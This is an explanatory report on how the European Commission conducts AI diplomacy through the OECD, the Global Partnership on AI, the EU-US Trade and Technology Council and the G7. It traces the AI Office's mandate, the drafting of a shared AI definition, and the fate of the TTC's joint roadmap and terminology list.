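# The European Commission's AI diplomacy in the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Trade and Technology Council and the G7

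## Who speaks for the EU on AI abroad, and what can they agree to?

The European Commission handles most of the European Union's talks with other governments about artificial intelligence (AI). The Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes laws, enforces many of them, and represents the EU abroad on most matters outside foreign and security policy. The Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, makes policy and passes laws together with the European Parliament. Within the Commission, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT) is responsible for AI, which its Directorate A handled until 2024.

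Directorate A drafted the AI Act, the EU's binding regulation on AI, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act takes a risk-based approach, in which duties depend on how much harm an AI system or its use could do. A few uses are illegal, risky ones need safeguards, and most systems face no new duties. At the June 2025 Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting, Juha Heikkilä, the Commission's adviser on the international side of AI, said the Commission estimates that 80 to 85 percent of systems fall into this last group (IGF, *Open Forum #30 High-level review of AI governance including the discussion*, 2025). He also described the Act as regulating uses of AI and not the technology, which is accurate for most of it, but the Act also places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, however their customers use them. It covers anyone who puts an AI system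 on the EU market, including American and Asian firms, so foreign governments have a reason to care about the EU's views.

Most of the diplomacy in question took place in four forums:

- The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies that writes policy standards, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024.
- The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body with the EU among its founding members, started in 2020 and merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024.
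- The Trade and Technology Council (TTC) was a forum for the EU and the United States, whose leaders set it up at a summit on 15 June 2021.
- The G7, in which the EU takes part although it is not one of the seven countries, began its Hiroshima Process on advanced AI in May 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers that October.

### From Directorate A to the AI Office

In June 2024 the Commission reorganised Directorate A as the European AI Office. The Office's legal basis, the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), had taken effect on 21 February, before the AI Act passed. The Office is part of DG CNECT rather than a separate agency. It works under that department's annual management plan and draws its officials from the department's existing staff.

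The AI Office had more than 125 staff and six units by May 2026, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. The units cover AI and robotics research, regulation and compliance, AI safety, innovation and policy coordination, AI for societal good, and AI in health and life sciences. The office also has two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs. No unit has international work in its title, but the safety unit, for example, probably needs to talk to foreign counterparts to do its job.

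Articles 2 and 7 of the January 2024 decision give the Office a mandate to contribute to the EU's international work on AI, but no power to commit the Union to anything. Article 2 lets it contribute to a coherent EU approach to international AI initiatives, provided it coordinates with the member states and keeps to existing EU positions and policies. Under Article 7, the Office is to promote the EU's approach to trustworthy AI, contribute to cooperation on AI regulation and governance, and help put international agreements on AI rules into effect, including by supporting member states that need help.

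The European Commission also left unchanged the roles of its other departments and the role of the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, in foreign and security policy. AI officials often work on one part of a much larger negotiation. Two executive vice-presidents of the Commission, Margrethe Vestager and Valdis Dombrovskis, were the EU's chairs at the Trade and Technology Council, where the agenda ranged from semiconductors and export controls to school broadband in Jamaica.

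The decision also gives voluntary international texts at least a formal way to influence how the Office applies the AI Act. Its recitals name the G7 code as an example of the international rules that the Office should help to implement, and Article 3 requires the Office to take international approaches into account when it encourages codes of practice at EU level.

### The adviser and his two reasons

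Heikkilä came to diplomacy from research funding. He holds a doctorate in linguistics from Cambridge and used to lead the Commission's robotics and AI unit, which played a large part in the EU's first AI strategy, in 2018, and its plan for coordinating national AI policies. The OECD's *Juha Heikkilä*, a short profile, also credits him with overseeing a funding programme that included a €700 million public-private partnership in robotics. He then became an adviser responsible for developing the international side of the AI strategy. He still held that post in June 2025, the last confirmed date, as the Commission's 2026 list of posts includes an international adviser but no name.

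At the IGF session he gave two reasons for the EU's presence in all these talks. The first is to promote its own goals of a level playing field worldwide for trustworthy, human-centred AI and practical cooperation on safety and on the uptake of AI in some key sectors. The second is that the Commission wants to take part when governments draft declarations and statements, so that these fit the EU's strategy and law and do not commit the Union to anything that conflicts with its own rules.

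The defensive reason partly explains why the Commission spends so much effort on non-binding texts. No voluntary declaration can override the AI Act, but the Act was only a proposal from April 2021 until Parliament and Council reached a political agreement in December 2023. Much of the diplomacy dates from those years, when an international text with looser definitions and the EU's name on it would have helped anyone who wanted to loosen the draft law. This argument is an inference from the dates. Heikkilä did not make it himself, but it fits what he said.

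### Who may approve a voluntary text

EU lawyers call such texts non-binding instruments, which state what the parties intend to do but create no legal obligation. The Commission argued in court that it could sign them alone, and lost.

The case was about Switzerland's financial contribution to the development of the EU's newer member states. Switzerland has access to parts of the EU's internal market and makes the contribution under a memorandum of understanding. When Croatia joined the EU in 2013, the memorandum needed an addendum to cover it. On 3 October 2013 the Commission decided to sign the addendum on the Union's behalf without the Council's approval, and the Council sued. The Commission relied on Article 17 of the EU treaty, which gives it the job of external representation. According to the Council's summary, the Commission argued that it needed no prior authorisation if the content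 matched an existing EU position. If the content was new, it accepted that the Council had to authorise the content, but not the signature.

The court rejected this in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Council v Commission* (2016), Case C-660/13. It annulled the Commission's decision but kept its effects in place until a replacement, as the Council's lawyers reported in the Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union*. In the Council of the European Union's *Follow up to Judgment in Case C-660/13* (2017), the Council's secretariat described the judgment as confirming that the Council has the policy-making power over both negotiating and agreeing non-binding instruments. That is the interpretation of the side that won, but the annulment alone shows that the Commission cannot sign for the Union by itself just because an instrument is non-binding.

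The two institutions then worked out an arrangement for handling these texts. The fullest picture of it in use comes from the TTC meeting of May 2023 in Luleå, Sweden, in the Council of the European Union's *Preparation of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council* (2023):

1. On 4 April the Commission told the member states' ambassadors that it intended to negotiate a joint statement. The ambassadors meet in a committee known as Coreper, which prepares the Council's decisions.
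2. On 25 April the Council authorised the Commission to negotiate.
3. On 3 May the Commission circulated a draft. Six specialist committees and working parties discussed it, among them those for trade, telecommunications and cyber issues, and national delegations sent written comments.
4. The Commission was to circulate a revised text before 24 May. Coreper could then confirm it and pass it to the Council for approval, with leeway for late changes that did not touch the substance.

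The Commission talks to the Americans throughout. The United States was to host the following meeting. According to the Council of the European Union's *Intention to negotiate a non-binding instrument* (2023), the US would write the first draft and the Commission would negotiate on it for the EU, consulting member states and seeking the Council's endorsement.

Member states changed the Luleå statement in May 2023. Their ambassadors approved it on 30 May, the day before its adoption, and only after the Commission had persuaded Washington to remove certain references, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 get agreement on softening language on China in joint statement*.

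The Commission also maintains its wider claim to represent the Union. The Coreper minutes for the turn of December 2022, in the Council of the European Union's *Summary Record* (2023), contain several formal protests by the Commission on this point. For example, it objected to a clause under which national representatives would "assist" it in joint committees on road freight with Ukraine and Moldova. These disputes do not reopen the 2016 ruling, because they concerned binding agreements and the bodies those agreements create, but they show how much the distinction between making policy and speaking for the Union matters to both sides.

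### One example: the TTC statement of December 2022

The same minutes cover the last days before the third TTC meeting, held outside Washington on 5 December 2022. Together with two leaked drafts and the final text, they show the procedure in unusual detail.

The Commission had announced its intention to issue a joint statement on 7 October and briefed Coreper on 26 October. On 18 November it sent member states a first draft, the Council of the European Union's *Submission of the (draft) EU-US Joint Statement* (2022), and asked for the Council's endorsement. Attached was the Joint Roadmap, a plan for EU-US work on measuring how trustworthy AI systems are. A second version followed on 29 November, the Council of the European Union's *Revised draft EU-U.S. Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022), with square brackets around wording still under discussion. The final text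 is the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022). The AI section changed as follows:

| Subject | Draft of 18 November | Draft of 29 November | Text of 5 December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared repository of AI metrics | "Could" support work at the OECD | "Would" support work at the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI | Same as 29 November |
| Privacy-enhancing technologies (ways to use data without exposing personal details) | A pilot project, its subject left blank, with a possible launch in early 2023 | In brackets: a feasibility project in a field such as healthcare | A pilot project in health and medicine, with no launch date |
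| AI and the workforce | Absent from the AI section | A finished joint study, with cases on hiring and logistics | Same as 29 November |
| Joint research | In brackets: sharing of data and AI models | In brackets: pooling of AI models and computing power | Experts to explore joint projects in AI and computing; no sharing or pooling |

The paragraph on the Joint Roadmap barely changed after 29 November. The substantive loss is in the last row, where an offer to share models and data became an offer to pool models and computing power, and then a plan to bring experts together. It is unclear who wanted the offer removed. The Commission's cover note of 29 November presents the draft as the latest state of its exchanges with the US, so the brackets could equally reflect American hesitation or a member state's objections.

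Elsewhere in the text, the verbs changed. In the first draft, the two sides had "made a commitment" to cooperate on charging heavy electric vehicles; eleven days later, they had "decided" to. A promise that they "will" compile information on digital trade tools became a "plan" to compile it. These edits seem intended to keep the instrument non-binding, although a few firm promises survived, such as the one to connect over 1,000 schools and children's homes in Jamaica.

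Delegations approved the draft only on the day of the meeting. According to the Council of the European Union, the ambassadors discussed it on 30 November and agreed to return to it once they had a revised text. They did the same with the next version on 1 December. The third revision was up for approval on 2 December, but the item was withdrawn. The minutes contain no formal rejection and no reason for the delay, so the file name of one leaked draft, which describes it as rejected by Coreper, overstates what happened. On 5 December all delegations voted in favour by written procedure, as the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2022) confirms. The version they approved has the same number as the one on the agenda three days earlier, so the final delay was probably about timing rather than a demand for another redraft.

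If one subject held up the text, it was more likely the EU's dispute with Washington over the Inflation Reduction Act, an American law with large subsidies for green technology, than AI. Marchal reported in *Europeans get impatient over US Inflation Reduction Act* that three meetings of a joint task force had brought no concrete progress by 23 November. The draft of 29 November still had a placeholder for the passage on the dispute. In the final text, the two sides noted "preliminary progress" and the US acknowledged the EU's concerns. No document links the delay to the subsidies, but the missing passage was the largest visible gap in the draft the ambassadors had on 30 November.

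### Other channels

The EU also conducts AI diplomacy outside the four forums. At the IGF session Heikkilä mentioned the G20, bilateral work with a growing number of partner countries, and the AI summits, where the EU had been active in Seoul and Paris and was preparing for the next one in India. The EU also belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, which has since changed its name. At the United Nations it works through its member states, especially on the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation that includes AI.

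## What does the EU do in the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI?

The EU is not a member of the OECD, but the European Commission has more rights there than an observer. These rights come from Supplementary Protocol No. 1 to the OECD's founding convention (OECD, 1960), under which the Commission's forerunners "shall take part in the work" of the OECD. The OECD calls this status unique. The Commission's representative may speak at any point in a meeting, while observers often have to wait until the end. The Commission can also propose text without restriction, take full part in drafting, and hold office in the bureaus that run the committees. It cannot vote, and it has no official part when the OECD Council, the organisation's governing body, adopts a legal act.

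The Commission's lack of a vote probably does little to reduce its influence. The OECD normally adopts recommendations by agreement among all its members. Most EU countries are members, and any of them can object to a text that the Commission dislikes. Committees also settle much of the wording before a text reaches the OECD Council, and in those committees the Commission can do nearly everything a government can.

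### The AI Principles

The OECD Council adopted the AI Principles on 22 May 2019, at a meeting of ministers. Japan had proposed international talks on AI governance in the G7 and the OECD in 2016, according to Yoichi Iida, the former Japanese official who chaired the 2025 IGF session, so the initiative was not mainly European. The Principles are an OECD Recommendation, which governments adhere to voluntarily, and they have two halves:

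- Five values apply to "AI actors", the organisations and people that develop, deploy or operate AI. They are inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability.
- Five recommendations apply to governments. They should invest in AI research, build up the data and computing infrastructure that AI needs, shape policy so that trustworthy AI can develop, prepare workers for changes in the labour market, and cooperate internationally.

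The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* records that in June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from it. The OECD Council has since revised the Recommendation twice. On 8 November 2023 it changed only the definition of an AI system. On 3 May 2024 it made broader changes, such as adding that people should be able to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

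The Commission's part in the 2019 and 2024 texts is hard to isolate. Its status allowed it to propose wording both times, and Heikkilä said at the IGF session that the EU is in all the key OECD working groups on AI, but this access doesn't show that the Commission influenced either text. The definition of an AI system is a better test of influence, because dated EU drafts can be compared with the OECD's text.

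### Who wrote the shared definition of an AI system?

The definition in Article 3(1) of the AI Act determines which products the Act can cover. The Commission's first version, from April 2021, differed a lot from the final one and described AI as software built with any of the techniques on an annexed list, which the Commission could update by itself. Member states deleted the annex and that power in their own draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). Parliament then replaced the whole definition in June 2023. The European Parliament (2024) published its amendments beside the Commission's original wording. The last column below follows the European Commission's *Article 3*.

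| Element | OECD, 2019 | EU drafts, April 2021 to June 2023 | OECD, 8 November 2023 | AI Act, final text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kind of thing | Machine-based system | Software (Commission); machine-based system (Parliament) | Machine-based system | Machine-based system |
| Objectives | Human-defined | Human-defined (Commission); explicit or implicit (Parliament) | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
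| Inference | Absent | Infers how to achieve its objectives (member states, in a recital) | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Same as OECD 2023 |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same plus content (Commission); content treated as a form of prediction (Parliament) | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Same as OECD 2023 |
| Environment | Real or virtual | Physical or virtual (Parliament) | Physical or virtual | Physical or virtual |
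| Autonomy | Varying levels | Varying levels | Systems vary in their levels | Varying levels |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | Absent | Only in a recital (Parliament) | Systems vary in it | A system "may exhibit" it |

Parliament and Council reached a provisional agreement on the AI Act on 9 December 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Reached Council and Parliament agreement on AI Act*. The OECD Council had updated its definition of AI a month earlier, and CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* reported that the EU was expected to adopt the new wording. The European Commission's *Recital 12* calls for the Act's definition to be close to the work of international organisations so that it can win wide acceptance.

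However, several of the OECD's changes had already appeared in EU drafts. "Content" was in the Commission's proposal two and a half years earlier. The idea of inference was in the member states' text of November 2022. Implicit objectives and physical environments were in a parliamentary draft of 3 March 2023, which Inside Privacy's *A Preview into the European Parliament's Position on the EU's AI Act* quotes. The Act seems to have taken from the OECD's final text only adaptiveness, as part of the definition itself, and the exact phrase about inferring outputs from inputs.

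Journalists and lawyers described the March 2023 draft as aligned with the OECD's definition, and political groups and industry bodies had asked for that alignment, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote*. But Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition* printed the two texts together, and they differ on objectives and environments, two of the points that the OECD changed eight months later. Most likely, Parliament's negotiators knew what the OECD was planning, though the OECD may have picked up Parliament's wording. The OECD said that replacing "real" with "physical" brought the text into line with other international processes. It also named alignment with rule-making in the EU and Japan as a strategic reason for the update.

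The Commission was well placed to carry wording between the EU and the OECD, because it could propose text at the OECD and took part in the talks between Parliament and Council. None of these documents shows that it did so, though, and the Commission lost the main features of its own definition. The case is good evidence that the EU and the OECD coordinated, but weaker evidence that the Commission persuaded the OECD.

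The two definitions are nearly identical, but some differences remain. The OECD dropped the phrase "operate with varying levels" because readers might think that a single system's autonomy changes over time, while the AI Act kept it. Recital 12 of the Act also excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people. This exclusion came from the member states' 2022 draft and is not in the OECD definition. The OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum on its definition in March of that year, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) warn against applying the Act's definition mechanically. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. A borderline product could therefore count as AI under the OECD's text and fall outside the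 Act.

### The Global Partnership before the merger

The Global Partnership on AI began as a project of Canada and France, which announced plans for an international panel on AI in December 2018. Discussions in the G7 then led to the launch on 15 June 2020. Fourteen countries and the EU issued the founding text, GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). (The partnership abbreviates its name to GPAI, which in EU law also stands for general-purpose AI.)

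A footnote beside the EU's name in the statement reads "Formal accession process ongoing", so the EU had not formally joined on launch day, although it counts as a founding member. The footnote gives no reason, but the EU's internal approval procedures are a plausible one, since even its voluntary texts need the Council's consent.

The partnership was meant to connect theory and practice through research and applied projects. Experts from government, industry, universities and civil society worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The founders also asked them to study how AI could help with COVID-19. Centres in Montréal and Paris supported the projects, and a third later opened in Tokyo. The groups mostly produced reports, for example on AI and climate change and on data trusts, which are legal arrangements for managing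 data on other people's behalf.

This setup made duplication likely, because the partnership took its values from the OECD's Principles and had its secretariat at the OECD, which had its own AI work and experts. At the IGF session, Heikkilä said that the two expert communities had overlapped. He also said that the partnership had a "better sense of purpose" after the merger, which implies that the Commission had found the earlier version somewhat aimless.

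### The merger of July 2024

In July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi, the members combined the partnership with the OECD's AI work and kept the partnership's name. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* describes three bodies:

- The partnership's Council brings together ministers and senior figures from business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community, and sets the overall direction. It is separate from both the OECD Council and the Council of the EU.
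- The Plenary meets twice a year and does most of the deciding. It approves the work programme, endorses policy papers and admits new members. Outside observers can speak but have no say in decisions.
- The Steering Group prepares proposals between meetings. It includes interested member countries, the EU, business, civil society and the expert centres.

The EU thus has a named place in the group that drafts the proposals, but its formal status is less clear. The OECD lists the EU among the members and notes that it takes part under Supplementary Protocol No. 1, which lets the Commission speak but not vote at the OECD. New members need the consensus of existing ones, and it is uncertain whether the EU could block a candidate alone. In practice this matters little, because 23 of the 46 member countries are EU states and any of them could object.

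A country that wants to join must adhere to the OECD Recommendation, show that it actively promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate qualified experts. It also pays €20,000 a year, a cost that should rarely stop a government from joining. The partnership had 44 members in June 2025, according to Lucia Russo, an OECD economist who spoke at the IGF session. By mid-2026 it had 46 countries plus the EU.

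The partnership's Council welcomed the two newcomers, Malta and Saudi Arabia, in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. Singapore and South Korea co-chaired the meeting, which took place alongside India's AI summit. Given Saudi Arabia's human rights record, its admission suggests that the members, including the EU states, read the second condition loosely.

The meeting's other results, as GPAI (2026) reports them, were a list of projects:

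- more tracking of national AI policies, with new live data on computing capacity and investment
- wider use of the Reporting Framework, through which companies publish how they apply the G7 code
- analysis of new developments such as AI agents
- a larger catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI
- a policy toolkit for governments, including those outside the partnership
- a study of AI in agriculture and other priority sectors

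The co-chairs published this as a summary, whereas earlier Council meetings had adopted joint declarations. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists four, from Tokyo in November 2022 to Belgrade in December 2024. A summary by the chairs usually commits the other participants to less than a declaration does. This one attributes its views to ministers and heads of delegation as a group, so it doesn't show what the EU asked for.

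### Did the merger reduce duplication?

At the IGF session, Heikkilä said that the number of AI forums and events was probably not sustainable in the long run, and called the merger a partial step towards fixing this. He also argued that the OECD's structures made the partnership more effective and would help it reach more countries. To avoid adding another event, he wanted the UN's planned dialogue on AI governance to take place alongside existing UN events. Melinda Claybaugh, a policy director at Meta, similarly argued on the same panel that the various frameworks already agreed with each other at a high level, and that governments should connect them instead of writing more principles.

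He seems to be right about overlap, since there is now one membership and one work programme instead of two. The savings are limited because the partnership still has more than 500 experts and all three centres.

The purpose is also clearer, but largely because of the OECD. Much of the February 2026 list continues OECD work, such as the policy database. Russo counted 72 jurisdictions in the database in June 2025, and by mid-2026 it covered more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). The two counts are not quite comparable, but the database is clearly active. The toolkit, an online tool that would suggest policies already tried in similar countries, has moved more slowly. OECD ministers approved it in June 2025, and it was still in development eight months later.

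His claim about impact has less support. Nearly everything on the list is data, analysis or guidance, and the summary does not name a government that changed its policy as a result. Abhishek Singh of India's IT ministry had asked at the IGF session how researchers in poorer countries could get access to computing power. The February list includes data on how much computing capacity exists, but nothing that would provide any. The expert work continues, and a workshop on how to check whether AI systems are safe and reliable is planned for 8 December 2026, according to the OECD's *GPAI expert workshop on AI assurance*.

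## What did the EU and the United States agree in their joint AI roadmap, and what came of it?

The Commission had one partner in the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), the United States, which is home to most of the leading AI developers. The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, by contrast, bring together dozens of governments.

The European Commission proposed the Trade and Technology Council in 2020, after a planned free trade deal with the United States had collapsed and President Trump had imposed tariffs. According to CEPA, an American think tank, the Commission wanted a forum that would keep communication open without the high stakes of another trade deal. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Adaptation or Atrophy* describes a more commercial aim, which was to promote trade and get better access to the American market. The Biden administration took up the idea and helped design the forum.

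The TTC held six ministerial meetings between September 2021 and April 2024, attended by the US secretaries of state and commerce, the US trade representative and two Commission vice-presidents. Below the ministers, ten working groups of officials did most of the work. Working Group 1, on technology standards, handled AI.

This placement made the AI work technical. DG CNECT's main counterpart was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American agency that writes technical guidance and does not regulate AI companies. NIST could agree with the Commission on how to measure bias, but it had no power to offer American rules that matched the AI Act.

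### The plan of December 2022

Ministers announced in May 2022 that they would draw up a joint plan. They published it at their next meeting, on 5 December. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) has three lines of work:

- **Shared terms.** The two sides would work towards compatible definitions of key terms. The Roadmap gives nine examples: trustworthy, risk, harm, risk threshold, bias, robustness, safety, interpretability and security.
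- **Standards and tools.** They would look for gaps in international AI standards and encourage more experts to take part in writing them. They would also build a free online repository of metrics and methods for measuring how trustworthy an AI system is.
- **Monitoring of risks.** They would develop a tracker of existing and new AI risks, based partly on reported incidents, and tests that both sides could use.

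Each line was to have its own expert group. In the short term, the groups would write work plans, compare existing terms, survey international standards, set criteria for choosing tools and settle on a method for tracking risks. In the long term, they would agree on the terms, fill the repository, create benchmarks for AI risks and forecast future ones. None of these objectives has a date, and they include a method for tracking risks but not the tracker itself.

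DG CNECT and NIST then presented the plan in cautious terms to companies, researchers and campaigners. According to the European Commission's *TTC Working Group 1*, they said that both sides would keep "full autonomy", that the TTC would not produce standards, and that the repository would come only "in the longer term". The audience asked about ChatGPT and other large generative models, and about how to involve human rights experts.

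### Binding rules and voluntary guidance

The Roadmap's appendix describes the EU and US approaches in turn. Under the proposed AI Act, high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, would have to meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight, and undergo an assessment before going on the market. The American examples were both voluntary. NIST's draft AI Risk Management Framework was a guide to help organisations find and reduce risks, and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was a set of five principles, including protection from algorithmic discrimination.

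The two sides did not try to close this gap. They acknowledged that they might disagree on who should assess risks, whether the law should require a risk management system, and how to balance regulation with voluntary measures. They also added a statement to the repository that the choice of metrics "does not constrain or prejudge the regulatory activities of the two parties". This suited both the Commission, whose AI Act was still under negotiation, and the American government, which had no comparable law. But it meant that a company could not count on a shared metric to satisfy a European regulator.

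The roadmap aimed for interoperability rather than harmonised regulation, as *The US-EU Trade and Technology Council's Joint AI Roadmap Provides Practical Steps* (2022) explained. This means the two sides use the same words and tests even where they impose different duties, so a company can reuse much of its work in both markets.

International standards were the most promising way to align the EU and US approaches. European standards bodies can take an international standard and propose it as a European one that supports the AI Act. The same document could then be optional guidance in the United States and a recognised way to comply with the law in the EU. But this depended on the standards bodies, which the TTC could only encourage.

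### What the expert groups delivered

The sixth and last ministerial meeting took place in Leuven, Belgium, on 4 and 5 April 2024, 16 months after the Roadmap.

| Promise | Position after Leuven |
| --- | --- |
| Shared terms | 65 terms in May 2023; 13 new and 24 amended terms in April 2024 |
| Work on standards | A comparison of each side's part in standards work, reported in May 2023 |
| Repository of metrics | No sign of it in the Leuven statement |
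| Risk tracker | No sign of it in the Leuven statement |
| Joint tests of AI risks | No tests announced, but benchmarks were a topic for a new dialogue between the AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute |

The two sides had probably launched neither the repository nor the tracker, since ministers tend to list whatever they can take credit for and they mentioned neither. At the previous meeting, in January 2024, the two sides had praised progress on the Roadmap without naming a new result, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Report on TTC's Trustworthy AI and Risk Management Roadmap*. The OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI serves part of the repository's purpose, but it is not a TTC product.

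The Roadmap predates both institutions and did not include the dialogue. Their leaders had briefed each other on their mandates, and in Leuven they committed to exchanging scientific information on benchmarks, potential risks and technological trends. The White House's published version of the statement describes this as a way to advance the Roadmap. Ministers never reported on the results because the TTC did not meet again.

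Planning for joint research also moved forward. The December 2022 plan was to have experts explore possible projects. American science agencies and Commission departments later set milestones for AI projects on extreme weather, energy, emergency response and reconstruction.

### The list of terms

The list of AI terms is the Roadmap's main product. The first edition came out at the May 2023 meeting in Luleå, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued US-EU Trade and Technology Council Joint Statement*. At the same meeting, the two sides announced a voluntary code of conduct, which later moved to the G7. For most terms, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* gives an EU definition, a US definition or both, followed by a joint one. For the joint definition, the experts chose one side's wording, merged the two or wrote their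 own.

The joint definition of "safety", for example, is the American one, word for word. Under that definition, AI systems should not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. The EU's definition is about reducing the risk of accidents in machine learning, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from developers' mistakes, such as giving a system the wrong objective.

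The EU's version covers only accidents, while the joint version could also cover a system that works as its developers intended and still endangers people. But the joint version applies only "under defined conditions", and the list does not specify who defines them.

The EU's text comes from a 2016 publication by Dario Amodei (who now runs the American AI company Anthropic) and colleagues, and the American text comes from an international standard. The US did not always get its way. The joint definitions of reliability and traceability are the EU's, and the one for profiling comes from the EU's data protection law, which both sides had cited.

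The terms the first edition leaves out are a bigger problem than its wording. The experts set aside 41 terms as "pending", including risk, harm and artificial intelligence itself, mostly because lawmakers were still defining them. Of the nine example terms in the Roadmap, the first edition defines five, lists risk and harm as pending, and does not list risk threshold or interpretability at all.

The second edition of the Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* was ready for the Leuven meeting. It fills none of these four gaps. The new terms include "prompt", "confabulation" (when a model's output contains made-up information) and "AI system", for which the experts used the OECD's 2023 wording. If the experts dropped no terms from the first edition, the second has 78.

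The list is meant to support a shared risk-based approach, so it is odd that it doesn't define risk. Timing explains the omission in 2023 but less well in April 2024. The European Parliament had adopted the text of the AI Act by then, and the experts took their definition of a deepfake from it. They could have used its definition of risk too, but a substantive disagreement may have prevented this. In the Roadmap's appendix, NIST's draft definition of risk includes good outcomes as well as bad ones, while the EU's account of high-risk systems covers only possible harm.

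The second edition also names the six experts who worked on it. Three came from NIST and one, Irina Orssich, from DG CNECT. The other two worked for CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and InTouchAI.eu, an EU outreach project. Two more DG CNECT staff supported them. DG CNECT therefore contributed directly to the text but relied on outsiders for much of the EU's expertise.

Outside experts sent 34 contributions on the first edition in late 2023. Of the 65 terms, 24 received no comments, which the authors consider evidence of an emerging consensus. With so few contributions, it is just as likely that nobody reviewed those terms.

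### Was it worth doing?

Science|Business' *EU and US set out plan to create rules of the road* (2022) reported early complaints that the roadmap did too little to protect democracy and human rights. Csernatoni (2023), in *Background Paper on the EU US TTC Cooperation on AI*, welcomed its aspirations but wanted concrete joint action, beginning with common definitions of the popular terms "trustworthy", "robust", "safe", "human-centric", "risk-based" and "ethical". The experts later defined only the first four.

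American critics cared more about efficiency. According to *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025), an analysis by the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, the Heritage Foundation, a think tank associated with Trump, considered the TTC ineffective, and some Democrats had similar doubts.

Another objection is that the TTC was least useful where the two legal systems differed most, for example on who must assess an AI system's risks. Neither side could change its laws through the TTC, and the experts avoided terms that lawmakers were still defining.

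Defenders of the TTC saw value in its gradual work. Table.Media's *Review of the EU-US TTC* called it "a policy of small steps" and quoted Bernd Lange, chairman of the European Parliament's trade committee. Lange remembered the lack of official contacts in Trump's first term and thought the most important thing about the TTC was that it existed. AmCham EU's *The future of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), a position paper from a business lobby, credited it with several successes but asked for clearer objectives and simpler workstreams. PISM also credited it with common AI terminology and much better information exchange.

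The TTC's defenders are right that it shouldn't be faulted for failing to merge the two systems, which it never promised to do. Judged against the Roadmap, which is a fairer standard, its results are still modest. Only the work on terms led to a substantial public product, which leaves out the most important term.

### After January 2025

In Leuven, the ministers promised to keep adapting the forum. Baccini's *The EU-US Trade and Technology Council bear fruit* reported that it then paused for elections on both sides. The Commission still planned to continue work on technology standards after Trump's victory in November 2024, according to a Euronews report cited in Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *The Future of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council (TTC)* (2025).

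By March 2025 the TTC had not met again, although its schedule called for at least one more meeting. Trump had also repealed an AI security regulation on his first day back in office, which left less common ground for a plan to align two risk-based approaches. PISM predicted that his administration would ignore the TTC rather than formally abolish it, and apparently it did. The Council of the EU's *EU relations with the United States*, last reviewed in July 2026, covers tariffs, energy and security but doesn't mention the TTC or AI.

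No EU-US body seems to have taken over the Roadmap. The dialogue between the AI Office and the AI Safety Institute did not need ministers and could have continued after the TTC ended, but it is unclear whether it did. In June 2026, during a dispute over access to American models, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the two sides needed to be "strong partners in AI" (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*). There were also plans that month for Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen to lead a dialogue with Washington on the EU's digital cases against American companies (*EU-Kommissarin Virkkunen soll Digital-Dialog mit USA führen*, 2026). It is unclear whether that dialogue has started or includes the AI Act.

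The closest thing to a working channel is Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply chains behind AI, such as those for chips. The Commission signed its declaration for the EU in June 2026 (EconoTimes, *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica*, 2026). The Commission said the declaration is not legally binding, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper. France was among the loudest sceptics because it saw a conflict with the EU's goal of relying less on foreign technology.

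Pax Silica has a different purpose from the Roadmap, but it soon faced the same problem with definitions. In November 2026 the US wanted to turn it into a wider economic security pact. EU countries objected to vague definitions and risks to their freedom to regulate, and there was a clash over the term "superintelligence", according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The TTC's experts had left "artificial general intelligence" on their pending list and had not listed superintelligence. Days later the US and nine partners signed a declaration that provides for five working groups, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*. It is unclear whether the EU was one of the nine.

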